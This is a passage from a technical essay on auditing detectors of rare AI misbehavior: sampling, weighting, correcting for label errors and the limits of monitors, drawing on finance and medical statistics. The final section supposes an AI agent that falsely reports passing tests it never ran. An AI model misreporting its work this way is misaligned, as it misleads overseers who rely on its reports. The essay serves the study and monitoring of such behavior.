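The 800 pairs in which both requests ask for quantities, or neither does, contain no information about how harmful and harmless requests on the same topic differ. Of the other 200 pairs, the harmful request asks for quantities in 180 and the harmless one in 20, so the odds ratio is 9. If the developer ignores the pairing, 580 of the harmful requests and 420 of the harmless ones ask for quantities, and the odds ratio is 1.9. The pooled figure is lower because the topic largely determines whether a request asks for quantities.

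Conditional logistic regression compares cases only within pairs and would give the correct ratio of 9. Because it doesn't estimate an intercept, it can't give the probability that a new request is harmful. Developers can use it to learn which features distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones, but they need other data to set a threshold.

If a researcher matches bankrupt and healthy firms imperfectly on size, so that the bankrupt ones are still somewhat smaller on average, any ratio that varies with size will seem to predict bankruptcy. Likewise, if harmful and harmless requests share a topic but differ in length, any feature that varies with length will seem to predict harm. Including size or length in the model usually removes most of this error.

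Weights are necessary when the sampling rate varies within a class. If a company keeps every harmless chemistry conversation but only one in 100 of its other harmless conversations, changing the intercept won't restore the real mix. Each of the other harmless conversations it kept has to count 100 times as much as a harmless chemistry conversation.

### Takeover models tested at realistic proportions

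Investors have a strong reason to predict takeovers, since shares in a target typically gain 20% or more when a bid becomes public. *Fifty years of research on takeover target prediction* (Tunyi, 2021) describes early studies that compared 50 targets with 50 other firms, or 40 with 40. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Takeover Predictions in the UK* (Yuzbasioglu, 2002), almost all the early studies claimed to classify 60% to 90% of firms correctly.

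Palepu challenged these claims in 1986. He criticized earlier researchers for training on equal numbers of takeover targets and non-targets without correcting for it, for testing on equal numbers, and for choosing arbitrary cut-offs. He then tested his own model on 1,117 firms, of which 30 became targets.

| | Picked by the model | Not picked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Other firms | 601 | 486 | 1,087 |
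| Total | 625 | 492 | 1,117 |

The model found 80% of the targets, but it also wrongly picked 55% of the other firms. Its precision was 3.8%, compared with a base rate of 2.7%, and its accuracy was 46%. On a test set with equal numbers of targets and other firms, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given an accuracy of 62%. Changing only the share of targets in the test set could therefore have made a model that was nearly useless to investors look like another success alongside those reported in earlier studies.

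If a target gains 20% and the other firms do no better than the market, a portfolio in which 3.8% of the firms are targets gains less than 1% over the market, before trading costs. Palepu found no significant excess return. Powell and Yawson write in *Are Corporate Restructuring Events Driven by Common Factors?* that the false positives reduced the gains from the correct predictions to zero.

Later researchers tried to pick fewer firms, with higher predicted probabilities of takeover. Powell (2001), in *Takeover Prediction and Portfolio Performance*, trained a model on 471 British targets and 471 other firms and chose a cut-off to maximize the share of targets among the firms selected. Tested on new data from 1996, the model selected 216 firms, and seven of them received a bid. A portfolio of the 216 firms did significantly worse than the market.

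de Jager (2020), in *Identifying Takeover Targets using Text Analytics*, applied text classifiers to American firms' annual reports and picked the 10% of firms with the highest scores. The thesis also reviews two studies with better precision than Palepu's. Danbolt and colleagues (2016) picked the top 20% of British firms each year, and Rodrigues and Stevenson (2013) combined several models to pick a few Australian firms in each of three years.

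| Study | Firms picked | Actual targets | Precision | False alarms per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palepu | 625 | 24 | 3.8% | 25 |
| Powell | 216 | 7 | 3.2% | 30 |
| Danbolt and colleagues | 3,545 | 302 | 8.5% | 11 |
| de Jager | 2,945 | 230 | 7.8% | 12 |
| Rodrigues and Stevenson | 77 | 18 | 23% | 3 |

These studies cover different countries and periods, so part of the variation in their precision may come from different base rates. De Jager's precision is twice Palepu's, but takeovers were also more common in de Jager's data. De Jager's best portfolio contained 18.1% of all targets in 10% of the firms, so its precision was only 1.8 times what random picks would give, compared with 1.4 times for Palepu's. Rodrigues and Stevenson achieved the highest precision, but it is based on only 18 correct picks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 34%.

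These models would all look better in a balanced test. None is accurate enough for a company that wants most flags to be correct, even though takeovers are at least ten times as common as events with a base rate of 0.1%.

### Events that resemble takeovers

Powell and Yawson studied why takeover models raise so many false alarms. The models use signs such as poor performance, low growth and high debt, which also precede bankruptcies, mass layoffs and sales of divisions. Tunyi reports that their British sample from 1992 to 2002 contained 482 takeovers, 82 bankruptcies, 360 sales of divisions and 631 layoffs. A two-class model treats firms with these other events as ordinary non-targets, but they are hard negatives, and there were more than twice as many of them as there were targets.

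Powell and Yawson therefore trained a model with five classes, one for each type of event and one for firms with none. It misclassified fewer bankruptcies and layoffs as takeovers than the two-class model did, and its error rates on new data were consistently lower. Danbolt and colleagues used a simpler method, removing firms at risk of bankruptcy from their portfolio of predicted takeover targets. The portfolio earned no excess return before the removal and 0.9% a month after it.

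Dividing the positives into classes worked less well. In 2004, Powell tried to predict hostile and friendly takeovers separately, on the theory that they happen for different reasons. According to Tunyi, the models still misclassified many non-targets as targets, and some years had no hostile takeovers. De Jager reports that buying only the predicted hostile targets was profitable, but the three most precise portfolios contained 15, 7 and 3 stocks.

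For AI detectors, this suggests giving harmless look-alikes their own labels during training, such as "security research" or "fiction about crime". Developers have enough harmless traffic to fill several such classes, but they seldom have enough positive examples to divide in the same way.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bankruptcy researchers can look up the base rate, because courts and registries record which companies fail and official statistics give the total number of companies. The rates are fairly stable. In most of the countries that Gruszczyński lists, the number of insolvencies changed by less than a quarter between 2015 and 2016, although in Denmark it rose by two thirds. By contrast, when Anthropic searched two sets of transcripts for unauthorized access to outside systems, the rates it found differed by a factor of about 2,500.

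Even for firms, what a score means depends on the population's bankruptcy rate. A score of 60% from a model built on a sample in which half the firms went bankrupt corresponds to a 0.15% probability of bankruptcy at Poland's rate of about 0.1%, and a 2.4% probability at Hungary's higher rate. An AI company that applies one product's base rate to another could make a much larger error.

The bankrupt firms in these samples are also real. Gruszczyński gives the example of 100,000 companies, 60 of which go bankrupt. That base rate, 0.06%, is as low as many that developers of AI detectors face. The researcher includes all 60 bankrupt companies, draws 60 of the others at random, and then subtracts 7.4 from the model's log odds to correct for the oversampling. This prior correction works because both groups are representative. Developers who train detectors on red-team attacks have no representative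 sample of real positives.

Bankruptcy has a clear legal definition, but financial distress does not. Platt and Platt note that earlier researchers had identified distress by layoffs or missed dividends, although healthy firms may have either. For their own study, they asked consultants who knew the industry to confirm each case. Deception by an AI model is more like distress than bankruptcy, because no official record shows when it has occurred.

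Research on false accounting is a closer match to detecting AI misbehavior, because some cases are never caught and stay among the negatives. Dechow and colleagues (2011) used enforcement actions by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to identify firms that had allegedly misstated their accounts. If the SEC catches a random quarter of the firms that do this, a model corrected to the recorded rate gives probabilities that are a quarter of what they should be. If the SEC catches mainly the obvious cases, the model also learns the wrong features, as would a detector of AI misbehavior trained on cases that an earlier detector found.

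Dechow and colleagues converted their model's output into an F-score, which compares a firm's risk of having misstated its accounts with the average firm's. A score of 2 means twice the average risk. This ratio stays correct if the SEC misses misstatements at random, because the misses lower the firm's estimated risk and the average by the same factor. An AI company that doesn't know its base rate could rank cases for review by a similar score, but could not tell from the score how many of the reviewed cases would be violations.

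Models of firms also become outdated, even when no one is trying to evade them. Tunyi reports that when Ambrose and Megginson re-estimated Palepu's model on takeovers from 1979 to 1986, it explained very little. Powell found in 1997 that the characteristics of British takeover targets changed over time. A detector's recall could fall faster than a takeover model's, because people who attack AI systems deliberately change their methods and a new version of an AI model may misbehave in new ways.

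Palepu's kind of test is also much harder to carry out for AI outputs. He could score 1,117 firms and later see from public records which 30 had become takeover targets. At a base rate of 0.1%, a company would have to label about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 30 positives.

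## How to estimate precision and recall from a sample of real traffic

A company testing its detector on real traffic can find positives with far fewer labels by oversampling suspicious outputs. This doesn't bias the estimates if the company knows the probability with which it drew each output and weights the results to match its traffic. The company also doesn't have to assume a pure base-rate shift, since the positives and negatives both come from real use. Estimating precision this way takes few labels, but estimating recall takes many more because the positives that the detector missed are scattered among a huge number of harmless outputs.

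Purely random samples are adequate for some measures. About 1,500 labels would estimate the running example's accuracy of 99% to within half a percentage point. Recall takes far more when positives are rare, and Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, derive how the number grows as the base rate falls. For a 95% confidence interval:

labels needed ≈ 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / (margin² × π)

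Estimating a recall of 90% to within five points at a base rate of 0.1% would take about 138,000 labels.

### Weighting the sample back to real traffic

An auditor first divides the outputs into strata, which are groups that the auditor samples at different rates. The simplest division is into flagged and unflagged outputs. Within each stratum, the auditor draws at random, and each labeled case gets a weight of one divided by its probability of selection. If the auditor labels 500 of 10,890 flagged outputs, each has a 4.6% chance of selection and a weight of 21.8, so it stands for 21.8 flagged outputs. The estimates are then:

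base rate = total weight of positives / total weight of all labeled cases

precision = total weight of flagged positives / total weight of flagged cases

recall = total weight of flagged positives / total weight of positives

These weights only affect how the auditor counts results, unlike the training weights that change the detector itself.

If every flagged output is equally likely to be sampled, the weights cancel out of the precision formula. *Dear Algo* (2026) used this shortcut to audit a language-model judge in a search and recommendation system. Out of 48,876 logged judgments, reviewers labeled 90 that the judge had rated irrelevant, 120 partly relevant and 90 relevant. The precision of the "relevant" rating could be calculated from the last 90 alone without weighting, which was necessary for measures that combined the three groups.

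The scores that define the strata don't have to be accurate probabilities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divides a model's answers into strata by its reported confidence, and points out that the estimate is valid even if that confidence is poorly calibrated. Random sampling within each stratum makes the estimate valid. A bad score makes it less precise but doesn't bias it.

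When reviewers pick cases because they look difficult, each case's probability of selection is unknown, so weighting can't correct for the choice. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that an audit of hard cases can reveal failures but can't estimate precision without a justified sampling model and weights. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a related finding from OpenAI, that simulating ordinary use of four GPT-5-series models predicted how often they would misbehave after release better than production data the company had selected adversarially.

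Discarding cases to give the sample a realistic mix wastes labels in an audit too. An auditor with 500 flagged and 5,000 unflagged outputs would have to discard all but 55 of the flagged ones to match the traffic in the running example, which would triple the margin of error on precision from 2.4 to 7.3 percentage points. Reducing hijacked sessions to 2% of the test set of Abbasi and colleagues would mean discarding all but 17 of the 831.

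### An audit of a million outputs

Suppose the company audits a million outputs from the running example, of which 1,000 are positive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,890 | 989,110 |
| True positives in the stratum | 900 | 100 |
| Outputs labeled | 500 | 5,000 |
| Weight of each | 21.8 | 197.8 |
| Positives in the sample, on average | 41.3 | 0.5 |

The labels on flagged outputs give an average precision estimate of 8.3%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. They also give a good estimate of the false-positive rate. If precision is between 5.9% and 10.7%, the detector has raised between 9,700 and 10,200 false alarms. Almost all of the million outputs are negative, so the false-positive rate is between 0.97% and 1.03%. Reviewers don't need to check unflagged outputs for this estimate, because an unflagged output can't be a false alarm.

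Recall is much harder to estimate than precision. The 5,000 unflagged outputs have a 60% chance of containing no positives and a 31% chance of containing exactly one. If reviewers find none, the estimated recall is 100%, but there could still be about 590 misses in the full million, and recall could be as low as 60%. If they find one, it counts as 198 misses and lowers the estimate by 18 points, to 82%, but there could be as many as 940 misses, and recall could be as low as 49%. These limits treat the number of true positives as exactly 900, although the audit estimates that too.

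### What a sample without errors shows

The figure of 590 misses comes from a simple rule. If a detector makes an error in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

upper bound on the error rate ≈ ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 5,000 unflagged outputs, the bound is 0.06%, and 0.06% of 989,110 is about 590. This bound is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7 / *n*.

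The same rule gives the number of negatives a developer needs to demonstrate a very low false-positive rate, such as the 0.01% that the running example would need for 90% precision at a base rate of 0.1%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.01% takes about 30,000 negatives if there are no false alarms, about 47,000 if there is one, and 63,000 if there are two. A detector is likely to pass the test with 30,000 negatives only if its true rate is well below 0.01%. With a true rate of 0.005%, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms, and with a true rate of 0.001% it has a 74% chance.

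Reviewers of real traffic only have to check the flagged outputs, whereas a developer building a test set has to make sure that all 30,000 cases are negative. At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector with 90% recall would correctly flag about 27 of 30,000 outputs, so reviewers might need 27 labels plus one for each false alarm. The bound assumes independent cases, so many messages from the same users provide less evidence than the same number from different users.

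OpenAI applied the same reasoning on its alignment blog to measure how often its models misbehave. In a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations, one observed event corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but a behavior needs a true rate of at least 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at all. The rates on WildChat predicted the rates in production well, for kinds of failure whose frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude. These rates don't measure what share of the misbehavior a detector catches, but the result suggests that a random sample of public conversations can help a company plan an audit before it has production data.

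### Sampling just below the threshold

Misses are usually more common among outputs that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs contain 80 of the 100 misses, and the other 969,110 contain 20. The company could then use half of its 5,000 labels on those 20,000 outputs and half on the rest.

| | 5,000 unflagged outputs at random | 2,500 near the threshold, 2,500 others |
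|---|---|---|
| Likely number of misses found | None or one | About ten, all near the threshold |
| Estimated recall | 100% or 82% | About 92% |
| Lowest recall the result allows | 60% or 49% | 42% |

With the labels split this way, the estimate will usually be close to the true recall of 90%. But the guarantee is weaker, because only half as many labels cover the outputs far below the threshold, and there could still be about 1,160 misses there even if reviewers find none. In about one audit in 20, reviewers will find a miss among the 2,500 outputs labeled there. That one miss will count as 388 and lower the estimated recall to about 66%.

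The near-threshold labels also help the company choose a threshold. If it lowered the threshold to include all 20,000 outputs, it would catch 80 more positives and raise 19,920 more false alarms, or 249 false alarms for each extra positive.

Sampling near the threshold can't rule out a kind of misbehavior that the detector doesn't recognize at all, like the AgentDojo hijacks that the text classifier of Abbasi and colleagues missed. To show that recall is at least 80% in the example above, reviewers would have to label about 20,000 outputs from far below the threshold and find no misses. The company can label fewer if it has other reasons to suspect particular outputs, such as flags from a second detector of a different type or complaints from users. It can then sample the suspect outputs more heavily, as long as it also samples from the rest.

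In Anthropic's search for unauthorized access to outside systems, the first pass set aside about 472 million transcripts, which Claude never reviewed. This was a sensible way to look for incidents, but it gives no estimate of how many the first pass missed. Even if Anthropic reviewed a random sample of a million of those transcripts and found no incidents, there could still be about 1,400 among the 472 million.

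### How many flagged cases to label

An auditor with a fixed number of labels has to divide them between flagged and unflagged cases. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out how the division affects the confidence intervals, using e-mail classifiers at Yahoo as their example. The more flagged cases an auditor labels, the narrower the interval for precision. The interval for recall is narrowest at one particular ratio:

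labeled flagged cases / labeled unflagged cases = √(odds that an unflagged case is positive / odds that a flagged case is positive)

Beyond that ratio, the interval for recall widens again because too few labels are left to find misses. It widens slowly, so Shang and colleagues generally recommend labeling extra flagged cases to get a better estimate of precision.

Shang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags about 3% of e-mails. A random sample of 5,000 gave estimates of 86.3% for its precision, plus or minus 5.3 points, and 56.1% for its recall, plus or minus 6.2 points. Yahoo wanted both margins to be five points or less. Shang and colleagues calculated that 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged e-mails, 4,605 in total, would be enough. A random sample would need about 7,700 e-mails to reach that margin for recall.

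Most of the improvement in the recall estimate comes from using the exact share of all e-mails that the classifier flagged, which Yahoo already knows and doesn't have to estimate from the sample. Using the known share with the original 5,000 e-mails would reduce the margin for recall from 6.2 to about 4.8 points, and the best ratio of flagged to unflagged e-mails would hardly reduce it further. The extra flagged e-mails mainly improve the estimate of precision.

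For the running example, the formula gives a ratio of one flagged output to every 30 unflagged ones. With 5,500 labels, the company would label 178 flagged outputs instead of 500. This would increase the margin of error for precision from 2.4 to 4.0 points but reduce the uncertainty in recall by only about 2%, so the company should keep labeling 500.

The intervals also depend on an approximation that needs at least five or ten cases in each cell of the outcome table. If there is one miss per 9,900 unflagged outputs, a company would have to label 50,000 to 100,000 unflagged outputs to expect five to ten misses. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time, but the classifiers had a precision of 90% and flagged at least 1% of cases. These results don't show that the intervals would work for a detector with a precision of 8%. When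 reviewers find few or no misses, exact bounds such as 3 / *n* are safer.

### Letting a model choose which cases to label

Importance sampling replaces a few strata with a separate selection probability for each case. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived the probabilities that give the most precise estimate of a classifier's error rate. If *c* is the classifier's confidence in its answer and *R* is its expected error rate, the chance of selecting a case should be proportional to:

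√[(1 − 2*R*) × (1 − *c*) + *R*²]

If the expected error rate is 1%, a case that the classifier scores at 50% is about 50 times as likely to enter the sample as one it classifies with 99.99% confidence. The auditor then weights each case by one over its selection probability, as before. When Sawade and colleagues tested an old spam filter on newer e-mails, labeling 70 e-mails chosen this way gave about as accurate an estimate as labeling 200 chosen at random.

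Importance sampling gave worse estimates than random sampling when the classifier was confidently wrong. A naive Bayes classifier, which tends to give extreme probabilities, misclassified several cases with great confidence, and importance sampling rarely selected them. Misbehavior that a detector misses and scores very low would cause the same problem in an audit. Small samples also regularly contained no errors, and the usual formula then gives an estimated variance of zero and a confidence interval of a single point. An auditor who trusted this interval would conclude that the detector never makes mistakes.

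Sawade's formula is for the overall error rate, which is a poor guide to recall when positives are rare. *Active Estimation of F-Measures* (2010), from the same group, extended the method to F1 and related measures. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) made it adaptive. Marchant and Rubinstein wanted to evaluate programs that find records of the same person or product in two databases, where one pair in thousands may be a match. Their method, OASIS, groups the pairs by similarity score, estimates the share of matches in each group, and uses each new label to update these estimates and choose which group to sample from next.

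The selection probabilities that are best in theory can be zero for some pairs, and the estimate might then never approach the true value. OASIS therefore draws a share ε of its sample at random from all pairs. This also limits how much any pair can count. If ε is 10%, the limit is ten times the pair's weight in a purely random sample. OASIS reached the same accuracy as existing methods with up to 83% fewer labels.

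Marchant and Rubinstein's 2020 framework extends the approach to measures such as whole precision-recall curves. They tested it on data with known labels, including a set with about one matching pair for every 1,075 non-matching pairs. On that set, the mean squared error of the F1 estimate was at least ten times as high with random sampling as with methods that favored likely matches. Precision-recall curves estimated from 5,000 randomly sampled pairs varied so much that Marchant and Rubinstein call them "essentially useless", while the curves from their own method stayed close to the true curve. On a balanced set of tweets, random sampling was competitive.

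These savings depend on how well the scores identify the positives. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines importance sampling with strata, so poorly calibrated scores harm the estimate less. Strata also help with AI detectors because the 3 / *n* bound applies within any stratum where every case is equally likely to be selected.

### Audits in working systems

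Pinterest has used a design like this every day for over a year to measure how many views go to posts that violate its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that the chance of drawing a post is proportional to:

number of views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the company's safety models, and γ controls how strongly the sample favors high scores. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. A language model labels the posts, and its mistakes need a separate correction. In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples drawn using the risk score as in samples drawn by views alone.

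A simulation with 10,000 labels per sample shows how strongly sampling should favor high scores. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising γ to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%, but at a γ of 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at a γ of 1. A γ of 4 favors high scores so strongly that a violating post with a low score rarely enters the sample, but has a very large weight when it does. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score worse at separating violating posts from the rest, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the intervals became up to 63% wider.

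Pinterest's system covers user posts and estimates a base rate, but one could use the same labels and weights to estimate the recall of any detector that had scored the posts. The number of labels would be a bigger obstacle for many AI companies. Dobi and colleagues describe typical budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, which are feasible only because a language model does most of the labeling.

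Research on choosing test cases for language models has concentrated on reducing the cost of benchmarks. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a second language model, with labeled examples in its prompt, to decide which cases to label next. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) presents a method that needs no training or access to a model's internal activations, and mentions safety monitoring after deployment as a possible use. Neyman allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcomes within it. To estimate the base rate in the running example, it would assign 23% of the labels to the flagged outputs, which make up only 1.1% of traffic. The paper's method came close to the best possible allocation on several benchmarks, but those results don't show that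 it could find one miss among 9,900 unflagged outputs.

A company with a small budget can combine audits over time. Twenty weekly audits like the one above would include 100,000 unflagged outputs and find about ten misses. If the estimated recall were 90%, that would be enough to give a range of roughly 83% to 94%. This works only if the detector and the traffic stay much the same for five months. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* counts a change in the judge, the sampling method or the mix of models as a reason to validate again, and a company that releases a new model every few weeks may never collect ten misses under the same conditions.

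## How labeling errors and unknown base rates limit the correction

The audit in the previous section assumed that reviewers label every case correctly, but both people and language models make mistakes. When one case in 1,000 is positive, a labeler who is right 99.5% of the time can report six times as many positives as there are. The formulas for precision and prior correction use the base rate π, so an error in π makes their results wrong too.

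### Correcting a measured rate for label errors

A labeler's sensitivity is the share of positives that it labels positive, and its specificity is the share of negatives that it labels negative. (For a detector, these would be recall and one minus the false-positive rate.) Every positive label is either a positive that the labeler recognized or a negative that it got wrong, so:

measured rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

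Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the one-step formula used earlier to estimate the base rate from a detector's flags, with a labeler in place of the detector. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

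Suppose a labeler with 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity checks a very large random sample in which 0.1% of cases are positive. It correctly labels 0.095% of all cases positive and wrongly labels another 0.4995% positive, for a measured rate of 0.59%. The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity the developer assumes.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
| 99.6% | 0.21% |
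| 99.55% | 0.15% |
| 99.5% (true value) | 0.10% |
| 99.45% | 0.05% |
| 99.4% | −0.01% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity halves the estimated base rate, and an error of 0.1 points makes it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 85% instead of 95% gives a base rate of 0.11%.

The variance formula shows the same imbalance. Let *r* be the measured rate among *n* cases, Se and Sp the labeler's sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of known positives and negatives used to measure them:

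variance ≈ [*r*(1 − *r*) / *n* + π² × Se(1 − Se) / *m*₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / *m*₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

At a base rate of 0.1%, π² is one in a million, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters. With 1,000 known negatives, uncertainty about specificity alone gives a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, more than twice the base rate. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the ratio of known negatives to known positives that makes the interval shortest, which for this labeler is about 320 to 1. Measuring specificity to within 0.05 points would take about 76,000 known negatives, and even then the base rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%.

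Medical surveys have this problem at much higher base rates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the estimate of specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of good data on error rates may be the main reason researchers seldom use the correction.

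A survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara, California, in April 2020 drew heavy criticism for the same reason. Of 3,330 people, 50 tested positive, or 1.5%. The test had wrongly flagged two of 401 blood samples known to be negative, a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so the Rogan-Gladen estimate is 1.1%. But the true false-positive rate could have been 1.5%, which would produce 50 positives even if nobody had antibodies. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, tried every combination of prevalence and error rates and kept those that could plausibly have produced the observed counts. The remaining prevalences ranged from 0% to 2%. For a survey in New York, where antibodies were far more common, the same method gave a range of 13% to 17%.

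Standard error formulas can hide this kind of uncertainty. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize analysts for treating a test's error rates as known exactly. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the probability distribution for the Santa Clara prevalence has a second peak at zero. A formula based on small deviations from the best estimate can miss that peak.

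Replacing negative estimates with zero doesn't solve the problem either. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier that judges whether two peer-review comments are similar. The classifier wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any measured rate below 3.2% is corrected to zero. Three errors are too few to set that cutoff precisely, since the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. An AI developer who reported zero violations on this basis would be presenting a failed measurement as evidence that there were none.

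### When the labeler and the detector make the same mistakes

Label errors can distort estimates of recall much more than estimates of precision. The detector in the running example flags 10,890 of a million outputs, 900 of them correctly. Suppose the labeler above checks all million outputs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. It confirms 855 of the correct flags and 50 of the false ones, so the measured precision is 8.3%, the same as the true figure. But it also labels 5,040 unflagged outputs positive, when only 100 unflagged outputs are truly positive, so the measured recall is 15% instead of 90%.

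Measured precision is too high when the labeler makes the same mistakes as the detector. For example, both may be language models that mistake crime fiction for planning a crime. If the labeler confirms 20% of the detector's false flags, it confirms 2,853 flags in total, and the measured precision is 26%, three times the true figure.

A general test of the labeler would not reveal this. The 1,998 false flags it confirmed are only 0.2% of all negatives, so its overall specificity could still be 99.5%. Correcting the measured precision with that figure would even raise it slightly, to 27%. The developer has to measure the labeler's error rate on the detector's own false flags:

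true precision = (measured precision − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of correct flags that the labeler confirms, and *b* is the share of false flags it confirms. With *a* at 95% and *b* at 20%, the formula gives 8.3% again.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If a developer then uses a related model to check the monitor's flags, both models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the flags are right.

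### Repeated labels and adjudication

A second label can remove most false positives with little extra labeling, because only the cases that the first labeler marked positive need one. If two labelers err independently and a case counts as positive only when both mark it positive, the false positive rate falls from 0.5% to 0.0025%, and sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%. For a true base rate of 0.1%, the measured rate is then 0.093%, which is close to the true rate even without a correction.

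Much of that gain disappears if the labelers' errors overlap. If the second labeler also mislabels a fifth of the negatives that the first mislabels, the two together still mislabel 0.1% of negatives, and the measured rate is 0.19%. A second label from the same language model is therefore much less useful than one from a person or an unrelated model.

Labelers can agree on most cases simply because positives are rare. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently checked 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and only eight conversations were on both lists. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

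The overlap gives a rough estimate of what both people missed. If every reported defect was real and the two missed defects independently, about 15 × 9 / 8, or 17, of the conversations had defects, one more than the two people found between them. If both tended to miss the same subtle defects, the true number was higher than 17.

In adjudication, a further reviewer decides disputed or suspicious cases. In another batch, Zhang, Wang and Lei had a skeptical second reviewer try to refute each of 147 suspected problems. The second reviewer confirmed 85, refuted 22 and left 40 unresolved, so between 58% and 85% of the suspicions were right, depending on those 40. This kind of adjudication can remove false positives, but it can't recover problems that the first reviewer never reported.

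In the audit of 5,000 unflagged outputs, the labeler with 99.5% specificity would mark about 25 as positive, although a sample of that size contains a real miss only about half the time. Having an expert read those 25 would prevent most of the error in recall.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use an imperfect judge. The judge labels every case and people label a small random sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a version called PPI++:

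estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain fewer suspicious cases than the full data, the second term raises the estimate. The analyst chooses λ to minimize the variance, which puts λ near zero when the judge is useless. The method doesn't need separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

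Adding a machine judge's labels to human labels helps less when the misbehavior is rarer. With unlimited machine labels, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, this cuts the number of human labels needed by 90% at a base rate of 10%, but by only 15% at a base rate of 0.1%. At the lower base rate, most of the judge's positive labels are wrong, so the correlation is weak.

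The human sample must also come from the same traffic. If a developer used a balanced sample with λ set to 1, the formula would give an estimate of 2.8% for this judge when the true base rate is 0.1%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator partly because it stays correct when the base rate differs between the two sets, as long as the judge's error rates don't change.

Those error rates can change from one AI model to the next. Fiedler had language models judge two AI models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on one model's answers and 1.38 on the other's, where a sum of 1 is no better than chance. In these tests, using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident finding that the more accurate model was worse. A developer who reuses a judge's error rates after releasing a new model takes the same risk.

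Fiedler recommends checking that sum before trusting a correction, but the check isn't enough for rare misbehavior. The labeler in the first example has a sum of 1.945, close to the maximum of 2, yet a tiny error in its specificity made the estimated base rate negative.

When positives are rare, people's time is better spent checking the cases the judge labels positive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator based on how often people confirm each of the judge's labels. In the example, the judge labels 0.59% of cases positive, and people would confirm 16% of those. Checking 400 of them would show that confirmed cases are between 0.07% and 0.12% of traffic. The judge's misses are harder to bound. If people also check 3,000 cases the judge labeled negative and find no positives, up to another 0.1% of traffic could still be positive. The base rate is then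 roughly between 0.07% and 0.22%. This estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't require knowing the judge's specificity to within 0.05 percentage points.

### Whether a transcript can show intent

All these methods assume that a correct label exists, but for deception it may not. Suppose an agent reports that its code passed every test, although it never ran the tests. If its written reasoning includes a plan to skip them because nobody will check, most reviewers will call the report a lie. If the reasoning doesn't mention such a plan, the agent may have lied or may have confused two log files. Its actions and its message to the user are the same either way, so reviewers can't settle the question by reading more carefully.

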